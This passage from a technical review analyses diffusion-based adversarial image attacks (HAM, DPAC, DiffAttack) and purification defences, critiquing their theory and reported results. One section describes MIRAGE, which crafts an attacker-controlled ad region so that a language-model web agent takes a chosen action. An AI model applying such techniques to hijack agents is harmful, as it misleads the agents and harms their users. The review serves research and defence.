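| Inception-v3 | 56.1% | 62.3% | 34.5% |

With ResNet-50 as the substitute model, HAM had an FID of 61.9, close to the clean photographs' 57.8. DiffAttack had an FID of 62.9 and ACA 71.2. HAM's LPIPS distance was 0.20, compared with 0.24 for DiffAttack and 0.73 for ACA.

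With ResNet-50 as the substitute, HAM's lead over ACA came mostly from convolutional networks, the same broad type as ResNet-50. On MobileNet-v2, for example, HAM's rate was 81.1% and ACA's was 69.8%. On the Swin-B and ViT-B transformers, the two methods were within a point of each other. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, HAM roughly matched ACA on convolutional networks but fell about ten points behind on transformers. HAM improved greatly on DiffAttack there, though its FID was slightly worse (64.7 against 62.2).

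ACA's better result with Inception-v3 may not help an attacker who needs a faithful image. Its LPIPS distance there was 0.71, more than three times HAM's, so many of its images may have changed too much to pass for the originals.

Wang and colleagues' ablation starts from a version that pushes at every step but uses a caption and ordinary guidance. Its FID was 69.7, worse than DiffAttack's, so intervening at every step didn't by itself produce better pictures than changing a single state. Replacing the caption with repeated self-attention lowered FID to 62.9 but didn't improve the transfer rate. Adding momentum and projection together then improved transfer markedly. The two weren't tested separately, so it is unknown how much the projection contributed. Momentum alone had already significantly improved transfer in ACA, so it could account for most of the gain. Adding the alignment last improved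 both transfer and image quality.

The experiment also lacks a version that changes only one state while keeping the prompt-free network, the momentum and the alignment. The results show that HAM's combination works well, but not that spreading the attack over the path is the reason.

### Disagreements between measurements

Three research groups compared ACA and DiffAttack with ResNet-50 as the substitute, and they disagree about which transfers better:

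| Measured by | ACA, average transfer | DiffAttack, average transfer | ACA, on Swin-B | DiffAttack, on Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues (TRAIL) | 63.3% | 67.3% | 53.8% | 55.6% |
| Wang and colleagues (HAM) | 63.9% | 60.4% | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| Wang and Cullina (AdvDiffEdit) | 55.4% | 61.7% | 48.3% | 56.4% |

The ranking changes even on a single network, Swin-B, so the different sets of networks behind the averages can't fully explain the change. On Swin-B, DiffAttack's rate is nearly the same in all three papers, while ACA's varies by more than 11 points, so the groups probably ran ACA differently.

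The LPIPS distances support this suspicion. Wang and Cullina report 0.137 for ACA, which indicates a mild edit. Wang and colleagues, using the same substitute on a benchmark of the same kind, report 0.725, which indicates a substantially different picture. If the second group's ACA images had largely lost their resemblance to the photographs, this would also help explain their high transfer rate. A distance score can't show whether an image still depicts the same subject, which is one reason Fazlija and colleagues had people judge images from such attacks.

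### Leaving the distribution on purpose

HAM is designed to keep the sampling trajectory close to the clean one, whereas *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) deliberately moves it away. The target is a web agent, a program that uses a language model to read screenshots and decide what to click. The attacker controls one region of the page, such as an advertisement, and tries to make the agent choose a particular action.

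MIRAGE adds the gradient of this goal and a term that rewards curvature during the last 30% of denoising. The curvature term compares the network's noise predictions at neighbouring steps and grows when they differ in size or direction. These predictions change smoothly on a normal trajectory, so the term pushes the sample toward states that are unusual for the model. MIRAGE includes the term because guidance by the goal alone often got stuck before changing the agent's decision. It also adds a limited amount of pixel noise to the darkest parts of the region, where people are less likely to notice it.

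The attack obtained the intended action in 95.7% of tests on one agent, compared with 73.6% without the diffusion part. Including diffusion raised the LPIPS distance only from 0.060 to 0.068, so leaving the normal distribution didn't produce large visible changes here. The late start and the small region probably limit the damage.

In a study, 30 people saw pairs of screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from another attack, and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons. Several of the other attacks put conspicuous text or pop-ups on the page, so the study shows that MIRAGE is less obvious than those attacks, but doesn't test whether its images look natural on their own. Dai and colleagues also report that making the curvature term too strong degrades the image, and that the agent may then treat the page as suspicious.

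## Removing the part of the push that follows the score

HAM subtracts the part of its gradient that lies along the predicted noise, on the assumption that this part leads off the manifold. DPAC (Distribution-Preserving Adversarial Control) builds its method on the same subtraction and offers a theory for it. Lee and colleagues argue that path-KL measures exactly how much an attack disturbs the sampling process, and that a low path-KL guarantees a low FID. They add that pushes at right angles to the score leave the density of the images unchanged. An attacker should therefore remove the part of the gradient that lies along the score and push with the rest.

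The formula for path-KL is correct, but the projection doesn't follow from it. Judging by the published numbers, most of the reported gain seems to have come from a difference in step sizes rather than from the projection.

### The price of a push

At each step, a random sampler draws the next state from a Gaussian with some mean and variance $\sigma^2$. If the attacker moves the mean by $\delta$, the KL divergence between the new Gaussian and the old one is $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. These divergences add up over the steps, so the path-KL is the average of their sum. Lee and colleagues work in continuous time, where the attacker adds a drift $g\,u\,dt$ while the sampler adds noise of variance $g^2dt$. Putting $\delta = g\,u\,dt$ and $\sigma^2 = g^2dt$ into the formula gives $\|u\|^2dt/2$ per step, and in total

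$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal P^u\,\|\,\mathcal P^0) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\,dt ,$$

where $\mathcal P^u$ and $\mathcal P^0$ are the distributions of steered and unsteered trajectories. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about how a drift changes the probabilities of random paths, makes the argument rigorous.

The penalty for a push of a given length is larger when the sampler adds less noise. With $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$ in Ho and colleagues' schedule, the penalty for the same push is 200 times as large at the last sampling step as at the first.

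If the sampler adds no noise, any push makes the path-KL infinite, because the unsteered sampler could not have moved from the previous state to the pushed one. The theory applies only when $g>0$, which excludes this case. The DPAC experiments nevertheless use DDIM, which is deterministic in its usual form.

### From path-KL to FID

The finished image is a function of the trajectory, so the divergence between attacked and unattacked images is at most the path-KL. Two further assumptions connect it to FID. One is Talagrand's inequality, $W_2^2 \le 2C\,\mathrm{KL}$. Here $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far images have to move, in the root-mean-square sense, to turn one distribution into the other. The other assumption is that the features behind FID change at most $L$ times as fast as the image. The result is

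$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}} \;\le\; L\sqrt{2C\;\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal P^u\,\|\,\mathcal P^0)} + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for the features not being Gaussian.

The bound is useful only if $C$ is moderate, and $C$ may be very large for data in separate clusters. In the two-image example, with images $-1$ and $+1$, suppose an attack moves 1% of the probability from one to the other. Then $W_2^2$ is 0.04 and the divergence is 0.0002, so $C$ must be at least 100. Moving 0.1% requires a $C$ of at least 1,000, and no finite $C$ works for every such attack. Photographs vary continuously within each kind of subject, which may keep $C$ finite, but nobody has shown that it is small.

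The inequality also gives only an upper bound on FID, so an attack with a large bound can still have a good FID. It bounds the FID between attacked and unsteered images, while the experiments measure FID against real photographs.

### The algorithm

For a picture of class $y$ and a wrong target label $y_a$, DPAC does the following at each of the last 20% of sampling steps:

1. Take an ordinary DDIM step toward $y$, from $x_k$ to a new state $\tilde x_{k-1}$.
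2. Compute the classifier's gradient toward $y_a$ at $\tilde x_{k-1}$. Call it $w$.
3. Remove the part of $w$ that lies along the score $s_k$:
$$u = w - \frac{w\cdot s_k}{s_k\cdot s_k}\,s_k .$$
4. Divide $u$ by its length to get a unit vector $\hat u$.
5. Set $x_{k-1} = \tilde x_{k-1} + \eta_k\,\hat u$.

The step size $\eta_k$ rises linearly to a maximum $\eta$, labeled "scale" in the tables. A run of 200 steps has 40 pushes. The gradient is computed directly from the noisy state, as in AdvDiff, rather than through the clean estimate, as in look-ahead guidance.

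Lee and colleagues first tried to change the drift, as their theory prescribes, but found that the pushes vanished as the steps became small. Fixing the length of each push solves this but, as they acknowledge, breaks the link with path-KL. Instead of path-KL, they report an energy, $\frac12\sum_k\|\eta_k u_k\|^2$, which leaves out the factor $1/\sigma^2$ and therefore gives early and late pushes of equal length the same weight. But late pushes add far more to path-KL, and DPAC makes all its pushes late, with the largest last.

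### The cheapest push is the whole gradient

Let $h$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the push, so that a small push $u$ gains $h\cdot u$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is largest for a given length of $u$ when $u$ points along $h$. Pushing along the whole gradient therefore gives the lowest path-KL for a given first-order gain. This contradicts the abstract of the DPAC paper, which states that, among all pushes with the same classification gain, the one at right angles to the score has the lowest path-KL.

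Suppose $h=(3,4)$ and the score points along the second coordinate. A push of $(3,4)$ gains 25, with a penalty of half its squared length, $25/2 = 12.5$. Projection removes the second coordinate, so gaining 25 then takes a push of $(8.33,\,0)$, with a penalty of 34.7. In general, if projection keeps a share $c$ of the squared length of $h$, the penalty for the same gain is $1/c$ times as large.

For random samplers, the cheapest attack of all is also known. If every finished image must fool the classifier, the smallest possible path-KL is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the ordinary error rate. The attacker reaches it, in the limit of small steps, by shifting each step's mean by

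$$\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_x \log \pi_t(x),$$

where $\pi_t(x)$ is the probability that unsteered sampling from the current state ends in an error. This is AdvDiff's update at strength 1, with the correct probability in place of the classifier's output on a noisy image. It uses the full gradient, including any part along the score.

A classifier's gradient at a noisy state is a poor substitute for $h$ because it doesn't account for how the remaining steps will alter the push. Later denoising may erase parts of the push, so projection could still save effort by removing them. But the attacker can't identify those parts from the direction of the score alone.

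### What a push at right angles to the score preserves

Lee and colleagues reach their conclusion by adding a constraint. They consider only pushes that leave the density $p$ of the noisy images unchanged to first order, which requires $\nabla\cdot(p\,u)=0$. Expanding the derivative and dividing by $p$ gives

$$u\cdot s + \nabla\cdot u = 0 .$$

The term $u\cdot s$ describes movement toward more or less probable images, and the divergence, $\nabla\cdot u$, describes whether neighbouring samples spread apart or crowd together. Esmati and colleagues derive the same condition for ordinary guidance and stress that only the sum of the two terms has to be zero. Projection removes $u\cdot s$ but does not force the divergence to zero, and it can create divergence where the raw gradient had none.

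A push that meets the full condition is useless to an attacker. For example, suppose the samples are points in the plane with independent standard normal coordinates, and the classifier gives the target label to every point in the upper half. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves the samples but leaves their distribution unchanged. The upper half still contains half of the samples, so the rotation does not raise the attack's success rate, as follows from the earlier argument about success rates.

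The same problem undermines the optimality theorem. In the theorem, the gain of a push is the average of $h\cdot u$, where $h$ is $g$ times the gradient of a function $\psi$, the expected final objective. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb E_p[\,h\cdot u\,] = g\int p\,u\cdot\nabla\psi\,dx = -\,g\int \psi\;\nabla\cdot(p\,u)\,dx = 0$$

for every push that satisfies the constraint. With the ordinary inner product, which the main experiments use, the theorem's optimal push is therefore zero, and no allowed push achieves any first-order gain. DPAC can fool classifiers only because its simpler projection doesn't enforce the constraint.

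In the same example, the classifier's gradient is $(0,1)$ everywhere and the score at a point $x$ is $-x$. At $(1,1)$, the projected push is $(-\frac12,\frac12)$, which moves the sample around its circle toward the top. At $(1,-1)$, it is $(\frac12,\frac12)$, which moves the sample up the right-hand side. If the attacker repeats this in small steps, nearly every sample ends up at the top of its own circle. The raw gradient is constant, so its divergence is zero, but the projected push has a divergence of $-x_2/\|x\|^2$, which is negative in the upper half, where the samples crowd together.

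Each sample then stays at the same distance from the centre, and its density under the original distribution is unchanged. The attack succeeds almost every time, but it collapses a distribution that filled the plane onto a half-line. Preserving each sample's original density is a much weaker property than preserving the distribution.

The example also contradicts the paper's bound for finite step sizes, under which the error from projected pushes disappears as the steps get smaller. Here the samples gather at the top however small the steps are. The proof assumes that earlier projected pushes don't add up to a significant displacement, but in this example they do.

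### One direction among thousands

At each step, projection removes the part of the gradient along the score, which is a single direction. With the earlier figures of 4,096 numbers in a latent and about 40 dimensions for the data manifold, more than 4,000 directions lead away from the manifold. Lee and colleagues describe the part along the score as normal to the manifold and the rest as tangential, but the rest can still include movement in the other directions that lead away from it.

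The score's direction is also largely random. The score is the predicted noise multiplied by a negative number, so DPAC removes the part of the gradient that resembles the current noise. In 4,096 dimensions, the part of a fixed vector that lies along a random direction has on average 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length, or about 0.02%. Projection should therefore hardly change the classifier's gradient unless it happens to align with the noise.

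The choice of metric also cannot make a difference here. Dividing every inner product by the noise variance leaves the projection unchanged, because the variance appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels. Lee and colleagues tested this version and found almost the same results, which they took as evidence that the simpler version is good enough. But the two versions are the same method, so the small differences between their results, up to 0.7 percentage points in success rate and 0.3 in FID, indicate how much the measurements vary for reasons unrelated to the method.

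### What the experiments measured

The main experiment used a latent diffusion model to make 13 images for each of the hundred ImageNet classes, or 1,300 in all. An attack succeeded only if a ResNet-50 gave the image the target label, which was the next class in the list. FID uses 2,048 features per image, and 1,300 images are too few to estimate the covariance of those features properly. Lee and colleagues accept that the absolute FID scores are unreliable, so they compare methods started from the same noise.

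| Scale $\eta$ | Raw gradient: success | FID | Energy | DPAC: success | FID | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 10.0 | 50.1% | 35.74 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 40.0 | 97.9% | 34.58 | 13.50 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 160.0 | 100% | 33.90 | 54.02 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 35.09 | 337.61 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 4,000 | 99.6% | 44.89 | 1,350.43 |

The raw-gradient method that the paper labels AdvDiff is a re-implementation with a different step rule. In the original AdvDiff, the targeted push weakens as the attack succeeds. The re-implementation rescales every gradient to a fixed length, so the push stays at full strength, and it omits AdvDiff's update of the starting noise. The poor FID of 69.37 therefore comes from fixed-length pushes along the raw gradient and may not apply to AdvDiff as published.

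At every scale, DPAC's energy is about 66% lower. Lee and colleagues conclude that 66% of the raw gradient's squared length lies along the score and that projection removes it. The numbers have a simpler explanation. The raw-gradient energies equal $40\eta^2$ at every scale, which is the total for 40 pushes of constant length $\eta$. DPAC's energies equal $13.504\,\eta^2$, which is the total for 40 pushes whose length rises linearly from zero to $\eta$:

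$$\sum_{k=0}^{39}\left(\frac{k}{39}\right)^2 = 13.504 .$$

The formula reproduces all five DPAC energies to the last printed digit. It also works for 50 sampling steps, where the window contains ten pushes. At $\eta=5$, it gives 250.0 for constant pushes and 87.96 for rising ones, as in the paper. The printed energies thus depend only on the step sizes, not on the angle between the gradient and the score, and the 66% comes from the gradual rise in DPAC's step size. The printed energies also don't match the paper's definition of energy, which uses the length of the gradient before normalisation and includes a factor of one half.

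According to the paper, both methods used the linear rise. If so, only the calculation of the energies is wrong, and the FID comparison is still fair. But the success rates suggest that the methods did not both use it. In a separate test, pushing only along the score fooled the classifier 3.5% of the time, so that part of the gradient contributes almost nothing to the attack. DPAC removes it and stretches the remainder back to full length, which should make the attack at least as successful. Yet at a scale of 0.5, DPAC succeeded only half as often as the raw gradient, which smaller pushes would easily explain.

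If the images came from these two schedules, a fair comparison must match the energies rather than the nominal scales. The table below gives estimates of the raw gradient's scores at DPAC's energies, found by linear interpolation between the neighbouring scales. The Inception Score rises when a recognition network classifies the images confidently and the images cover many classes, so higher is better.

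| DPAC scale | Energy | FID, DPAC | FID, raw gradient | Inception Score, DPAC | Inception Score, raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 34.6 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 338 | 35.1 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| 10 | 1,350 | 44.9 | 44.7 | 22.9 | 24.1 |

At the highest scale, the gap of 24 FID points disappears. At the lower scales, DPAC keeps an FID advantage of about one point but does slightly worse on the Inception Score. The better FID may come from the projection or from the timing of the pushes, since a rising schedule puts more of the energy into the last steps. It may also be due to chance. In a test with three random seeds at 50 steps and a scale of 7, FID was 35.26 for DPAC and 35.70 for the raw gradient, each with a margin of about 0.5.

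That test is also evidence against the claim that 66% of the raw gradient lies along the score. Pushing only along the score gave an FID of 58.44. If 66% of the raw gradient's squared length were in that direction, each 7-unit push would have had a harmful component of 5.7 units. But the raw gradient's FID was less than half a point worse than DPAC's, so the harmful component was probably small, as expected from the estimate for random directions.

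The high-scale results support a simpler conclusion, that image quality depends on the total squared length of the pushes, or their energy. Ten raw-gradient pushes of length 10 and forty of length 5 both have an energy of 1,000, and their FID scores were 39.92 and 39.90. For DPAC, energies of 352 and 338 gave scores of 35.05 and 35.09. Lee and colleagues attribute the raw gradient's decline in longer runs to discretisation error, but a 200-step run also has four times as many pushes of the same length as a 50-step run, and therefore four times the energy.

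An attacker can avoid the collapse without projection by using a smaller scale. The raw gradient fooled the classifier every time at a scale of 1, so a scale of 10 used a hundred times the energy needed.

### Similar ideas in ordinary image generation

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also treat one direction of a guidance push differently from the rest. They are meant to make images match a caption or a reference without looking garish or distorted, and none was tested in attacks on a classifier. Most of them modify classifier-free guidance, whose push is the difference between two predictions of the same diffusion network. That difference may well have a substantial part along the score, because both predictions are scores. A classifier's gradient has no such connection to the score, so a method that helps with captions may not help with attacks.

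Esmati and colleagues start from the full condition for preserving a density. Their method, AdaMaG, splits the guidance $g$ into a part $g^{\parallel}$ along the score and a part $g^{\perp}$ at right angles to it, and applies

$$\omega(t)\,g^{\perp} + \beta\,g^{\parallel} .$$

The weight $\beta$ is small and fixed, while $\omega(t)$ starts high and falls as the image becomes clean. The falling schedule accounts for the divergence, which takes too much computation to calculate during sampling. In separate estimates with random probe vectors, the divergence was small for most of the run and rose sharply near the end. The method doesn't try to eliminate the divergence because, in the paper's interpretation, it supplies the actual conditioning signal. This agrees with the rotation example, where a push that preserves the density can't change how many samples belong to each class.

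In their ablation on Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary guidance had an FID of 32.64. Removing the part along the score completely lowered it to 31.47, and keeping a little of it ($\beta=0.1$) gave 31.39. Adding the falling schedule lowered the FID to 29.29. The schedule therefore helped more than the removal did, and complete removal was no better than partial removal.

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, reduce the part along the score to a tenth instead of removing it. They choose a matrix $M$ that assigns a cost to movement in each direction and prove, again with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that the most efficient push is $M^{-1}$ times the gradient. If movement along the unit vector $n$ of the score costs $\rho$ times as much as any other movement, the push becomes

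$$M^{-1}v = v - \Bigl(1-\frac1\rho\Bigr)(n\cdot v)\,n .$$

With $\rho=1$, movement in every direction is penalized equally, as in path-KL, and the best push is the raw gradient. Full projection is the limit as $\rho$ goes to infinity. The theorem thus shows that DPAC would need a reason to penalize movement along the score more than path-KL does. Jia and colleagues assume that the score is approximately normal to the manifold, so their matrix also singles out only one of the many normal directions. A second version, Auto-MOG, adds penalties estimated from the variance of the network's internal features and adjusts the guidance strength at every step to keep the push in proportion to the score.

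On Stable Diffusion XL, FID was 26.20 with $\rho=1$, 25.75 with $\rho=10$ and 26.50 with $\rho=50$. Caption match rose from 33.70 to 34.35 and then fell to 32.10. Such a large drop is hard to explain from the formula, because raising $\rho$ from 10 to 50 only reduces the remaining part of the push along the score from 10% to 2%. Esmati and colleagues reduced a small weight to zero on another model and saw almost no change.

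Much of the benefit appears when ordinary guidance is too strong. On Stable Diffusion XL, lowering its strength from 15 to 7.5 improved FID from 26.29 to 25.90, and Auto-MOG reached 25.10. In a blind comparison, 37 participants preferred Auto-MOG to ordinary guidance in 52.5% to 70.6% of cases, depending on the model, so viewers can notice the difference, at least at the strengths tested.

TAG uses "tangential" in a different sense from DPAC. Cho and colleagues split each sampling step into a part along the current state $x$, which changes the length of $x$, and a part at right angles to $x$, which they amplify. They prove that, to first order, this raises the log-density of the state, whereas DPAC's tangential pushes are meant to leave the density unchanged. A higher density doesn't guarantee a more natural image, as Theis showed with coin tosses.

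Without a caption, TAG improved the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 58.41 to 46.20. On Qwen-Image, a stronger and more recent model, it worsened FID from 57.53 to 59.84 but improved two automatic measures of perceived quality. Esmati and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 with ordinary caption guidance and got an FID of 32.62 both with and without TAG. TAG seems to help weaker samplers most.

*DiffRGD* (Liao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) constrains the noise that a random sampler adds at each step. In $n$ dimensions this noise can be written as $\sigma r u$, where the length $r$ and the direction $u$ are independent and every direction is equally likely. DiffRGD draws $r$ at random and keeps it fixed, then adjusts the direction with three gradient steps, using look-ahead guidance. After each gradient step it rescales the noise so that the new state lies at distance $\sigma r$ from the sampler's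 mean.

Only the guided state's distance from the mean keeps the right distribution, although Liao and colleagues say that the state stays within the original Gaussian distribution. Its direction is no longer random, just as the samples in the plane kept their distance from the centre while gathering at the top. The constraint is also loose. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, so the noise has a typical length of about $443\,\sigma$. The sphere allows all of that length to point in the attacker's direction. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian by as much would give a KL divergence of about 98,000 nats, while the minimum for a successful attack in the earlier example was 4.4.

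DiffRGD still improves on similar methods. When guided to generate faces that match a given layout, it reached an overlap of 0.74 with the layout at an FID of 80.7. DSG, an earlier method that also keeps the state on a sphere, reached 0.76 at an FID of 110.0. But stronger guidance raised DiffRGD's FID to 108.3 at an overlap of 0.86, so the images drift as the push grows. These figures come from only 100 images.

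| Method | Reference direction | Treatment of the part along it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAC | score | removed | last 20% of steps, rising |
| AdaMaG | score | small fixed weight | whole run, with the rest falling |
| Manifold-optimal guidance | score | reduced to a tenth | whole run |
| TAG | current state | kept, while the rest is amplified | whole run or early steps |
| DiffRGD | noise added at this step | removed, then length restored | whole run |

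The methods differ most in timing. AdaMaG weakens guidance toward the end, and in one test TAG worked best when limited to the first 60% of the noise schedule, with an FID of 63.9 compared with 69.4 for the last 40%. DPAC favors the late steps, and its own experiment suggests that an attack needs them to succeed. With a guidance scale of 5 and 50 sampling steps, Lee and colleagues applied the pushes in either the first 20% of steps or the last 20%. The early pushes produced the target label 0.25% of the time, with an FID of 40.43, while the late ones produced it 93.3% of the time, with an FID of 34.46. The classifier computed the early gradients from images that were still almost entirely noise. Look-ahead guidance would give it a cleaner image at those steps, but the experiment didn't include it.

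## Whether purification and robust training stop these attacks

The owner of a classifier can defend it by cleaning every image before classification, or by training it on attacked images. Purification, which cleans images with a diffusion model, removes most pixel noise but leaves many of the changes that sampling attacks make. Training on pixel noise usually helps even less against sampling attacks.

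### How DiffPure works

The standard purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It treats every incoming image $x_a$ the same way, attacked or not:

1. Add noise in a single step, $x = \alpha x_a + \sqrt{h}\,\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the noise level is typically 10% of the way through the forward process, and on ImageNet 15%. On the usual schedule, this means $h \approx 0.10$ and $h \approx 0.21$.
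2. Denoise the result with a random sampler until a clean image remains.
3. Give that image to the classifier.

DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier or the diffusion model. The noise it adds must be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the image's content. Even at the chosen noise level, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 67.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs after DiffPure had processed them.

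Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise steadily reduces the KL divergence between clean and attacked images. The theorem gives no rate, and in the line example the rate depends on direction. If an attack shifts every image by $m$, the divergence after noising is $\alpha^2m^2/2$ for a shift along the line and $\alpha^2m^2/(2h)$ for a shift off the line. At $h=0.21$, the noise removes only 21% of the original divergence along the line. Off the line, the divergence falls from infinity to a finite value, which is close to zero for a small shift.

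Denoising widens the difference. The full round trip at $h=0.21$ keeps 79% of a change along the line and about 0.04% of a change off it, according to the formulas given earlier for the random sampler. Purification should therefore remove normal perturbations but leave tangential ones mostly intact.

The round trip also moves every image along the line at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, because the sampler randomly fills in whatever the noise hid. Yuezhang and Wei (2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. Attacked images were 1.08 from their originals in Euclidean distance before purification and 3.64 after it. When the researchers held the purifier's random draws fixed, however, purification shrank the radius of a group of slightly different versions of one image from 1.00 to 0.24. They conclude that purification compresses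 changes off the manifold and largely preserves changes along it.

### Which attacks survive

Dai and colleagues tested DiffPure on adversarial images made to fool a ResNet-50. After purification, AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks with limited pixel changes, still succeeded 22.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for AdvDiff and 75.2% for its untargeted version. These figures include images misclassified because the purifier damaged them. Such images are unlikely to account for more than AutoAttack's 22.2%, so at least 19 percentage points of AdvDiff's rate probably come from adversarial changes that survived purification.

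The order matches the prediction, but DiffPure still reduced targeted AdvDiff's success rate from 99.8% to 41.6%. Denoising evidently removed much of the change the attack had made, as expected when a classifier gradient is added without filtering. The untargeted version keeps altering the image after the classifier is fooled, so its images may still be misclassified after losing part of the change.

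Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, all made against a ResNet-50. DIM and TIM add noise that changes each pixel by no more than a set amount. NCF recolours a photograph without using a diffusion model.

| Attack | ResNet-50, no defence | After DiffPure | Inception-v3, ordinary training | Inception-v3, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 95.3% | 26.8% | 70.7% | 25.3% |
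| TIM | 89.5% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| NCF | 89.8% | 84.1% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| ACA | 81.4% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| DiffAttack | 96.4% | 78.0% | 65.7% | 62.1% |
| HAM | 95.2% | 83.9% | 69.5% | 68.0% |

The classifier behind DiffPure was probably also a ResNet-50. NCF succeeded at most 72.3% of the time on the nine other networks, even without a defense, so a success rate of 84.1% would be surprising on any of them.

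The clearest comparison is between DIM and NCF, whose images were almost equally far from the originals by LPIPS (0.41 and 0.42). DiffPure stopped most of DIM's attacks but hardly any of NCF's, so survival depends on the kind of change and not just its size. Natural photographs vary much more in colour than in fine noise, so a denoiser is unlikely to undo a colour shift. Nie and colleagues had already said that DiffPure, their method, can't defend against colour changes. *NAPPure* (2025) makes the related point that standard purification suits attacks that add a perturbation to the image, and that other kinds need a different method.

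HAM's 83.9% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that its manifold techniques help, since recolouring does as well without them. An image can also survive DiffPure without looking realistic. Wang and colleagues describe the colours in NCF's recoloured images as unnatural.

Purification can also undo attacks made with a diffusion model. Kollovieh and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with ScoreAG and then applied DiffPure. Accuracy was 88.6%, against 89.0% on clean images, so DiffPure undid almost all of the attack. ScoreAG's changes may have been mostly off the manifold. They may also have moved images along it into small regions where the classifier errs, and the purifier's random displacement would easily move them out again.

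### Two results for DiffAttack

DiffAttack, the image-editing attack, succeeded 30.6% of the time after DiffPure purification in Dai and colleagues' test and 78.0% in Wang and colleagues' test. Dai and colleagues attacked images from a latent diffusion model, so that all methods would start from generated images, while Wang and colleagues attacked photographs. Generated images tend to be typical examples of their class, which a classifier recognises easily, so an attack has to change them more to cause a misclassification.

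The purifier may also cause more errors on photographs than on generated pictures, but this can't explain the whole 47-point gap, because DIM's result suggests that the purifier's own errors on the photographs were no more than about 27%. The size of the edits probably contributed as well, since DiffAttack's images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.15 in the first test and 0.24 in the second. Different noise levels in the purifier could matter too. Success rates after DiffPure are therefore comparable only within each of these papers.

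### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training usually uses photographs with bounded noise added, and it works against that noise. In Dai and colleagues' MNIST test, it cut PGD's success rate against a small network from 99.8% to 25.6%, but AdvDiff's only from 94.2% to 88.6%. On ImageNet, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 95.1% to 56.2% and AdvDiff's from 99.8% to 92.4%. The last two columns of the table above show the same pattern for attacks that transfer from another network, with adversarial training lowering DIM's success rate by 45 percentage points and HAM's by only 1.5.

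The training covers only a small neighbourhood of each photograph, and ScoreAG's change to the tiger shark went far outside it. In the line example, training with bounded noise makes the classifier ignore $x_2$, but a region of errors lies 0.9 further along the line, far outside the range of the training images.

Even among older attacks, robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over well to another. Nie and colleagues cite results for StAdv, an attack that slightly shifts the positions of pixels. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on bounded noise kept 49.0% accuracy against that noise but 4.8% against StAdv. One trained on StAdv kept 53.9% against StAdv but 0.1% against the noise.

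ScoreAG fooled adversarially trained classifiers more often than classifiers protected by DiffPure in Kollovieh and colleagues' experiments. Classifiers trained against noise bounded in the maximum norm kept 68% to 74% accuracy against bounded attacks, but only 39% to 48% against ScoreAG. DiffPure kept 88.6% against ScoreAG, but the comparison is uneven because the attacker used the gradients of the trained classifiers and ignored the purifier. Some of the successful attacks on the trained classifiers may also have changed the true class of the image, since following a robust classifier's gradient tends to draw the target class.

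The StAdv result suggests that training on images from sampling attacks would help against those attacks. Kollovieh and colleagues suggest making such images with ScoreAG at low strength, but they didn't train a classifier on them. Any images with flipped labels would teach the classifier mistakes. Some of the classifiers they tested had trained on extra generated images, made without adversarial guidance, but this didn't prevent the drop under ScoreAG.

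The purifier can also be trained on adversarial perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) does this with a diffusion model, after reshaping the perturbations to look more like Gaussian noise, and reports better robustness on several datasets. These perturbations are still noise, so the method may do little against a change of colour or content.

### Attacks on the purifier itself

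The sampling attacks in these tests targeted a classifier without a purifier in front of it. An attacker who knows about the purifier can try to differentiate through it, as Diff-PGD does with its own short process of adding and removing noise. This is difficult with a full-length purifier because the calculation runs through hundreds of network evaluations, which takes a lot of memory and can make the gradient vanish or explode. The purifier's random draws also change on every run.

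Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second equation for the gradient. Under their attack, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Kang, Song and Li (2023) published *DiffAttack*, a different method from the image-editing attack of the same name. It targets the purifier's intermediate steps by driving the denoised states away from the noised states at the same noise levels, so that the purifier reconstructs the image badly. It also recomputes the steps in short segments, which keeps memory use nearly constant. *DiffAttack* reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it reduced accuracy from 40.93% to 28.13%.

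Other tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended using the exact gradient averaged over several random draws, and measured 46.84% this way. *ADBM* (2024) found the original tests insufficient and measured 45.83%.

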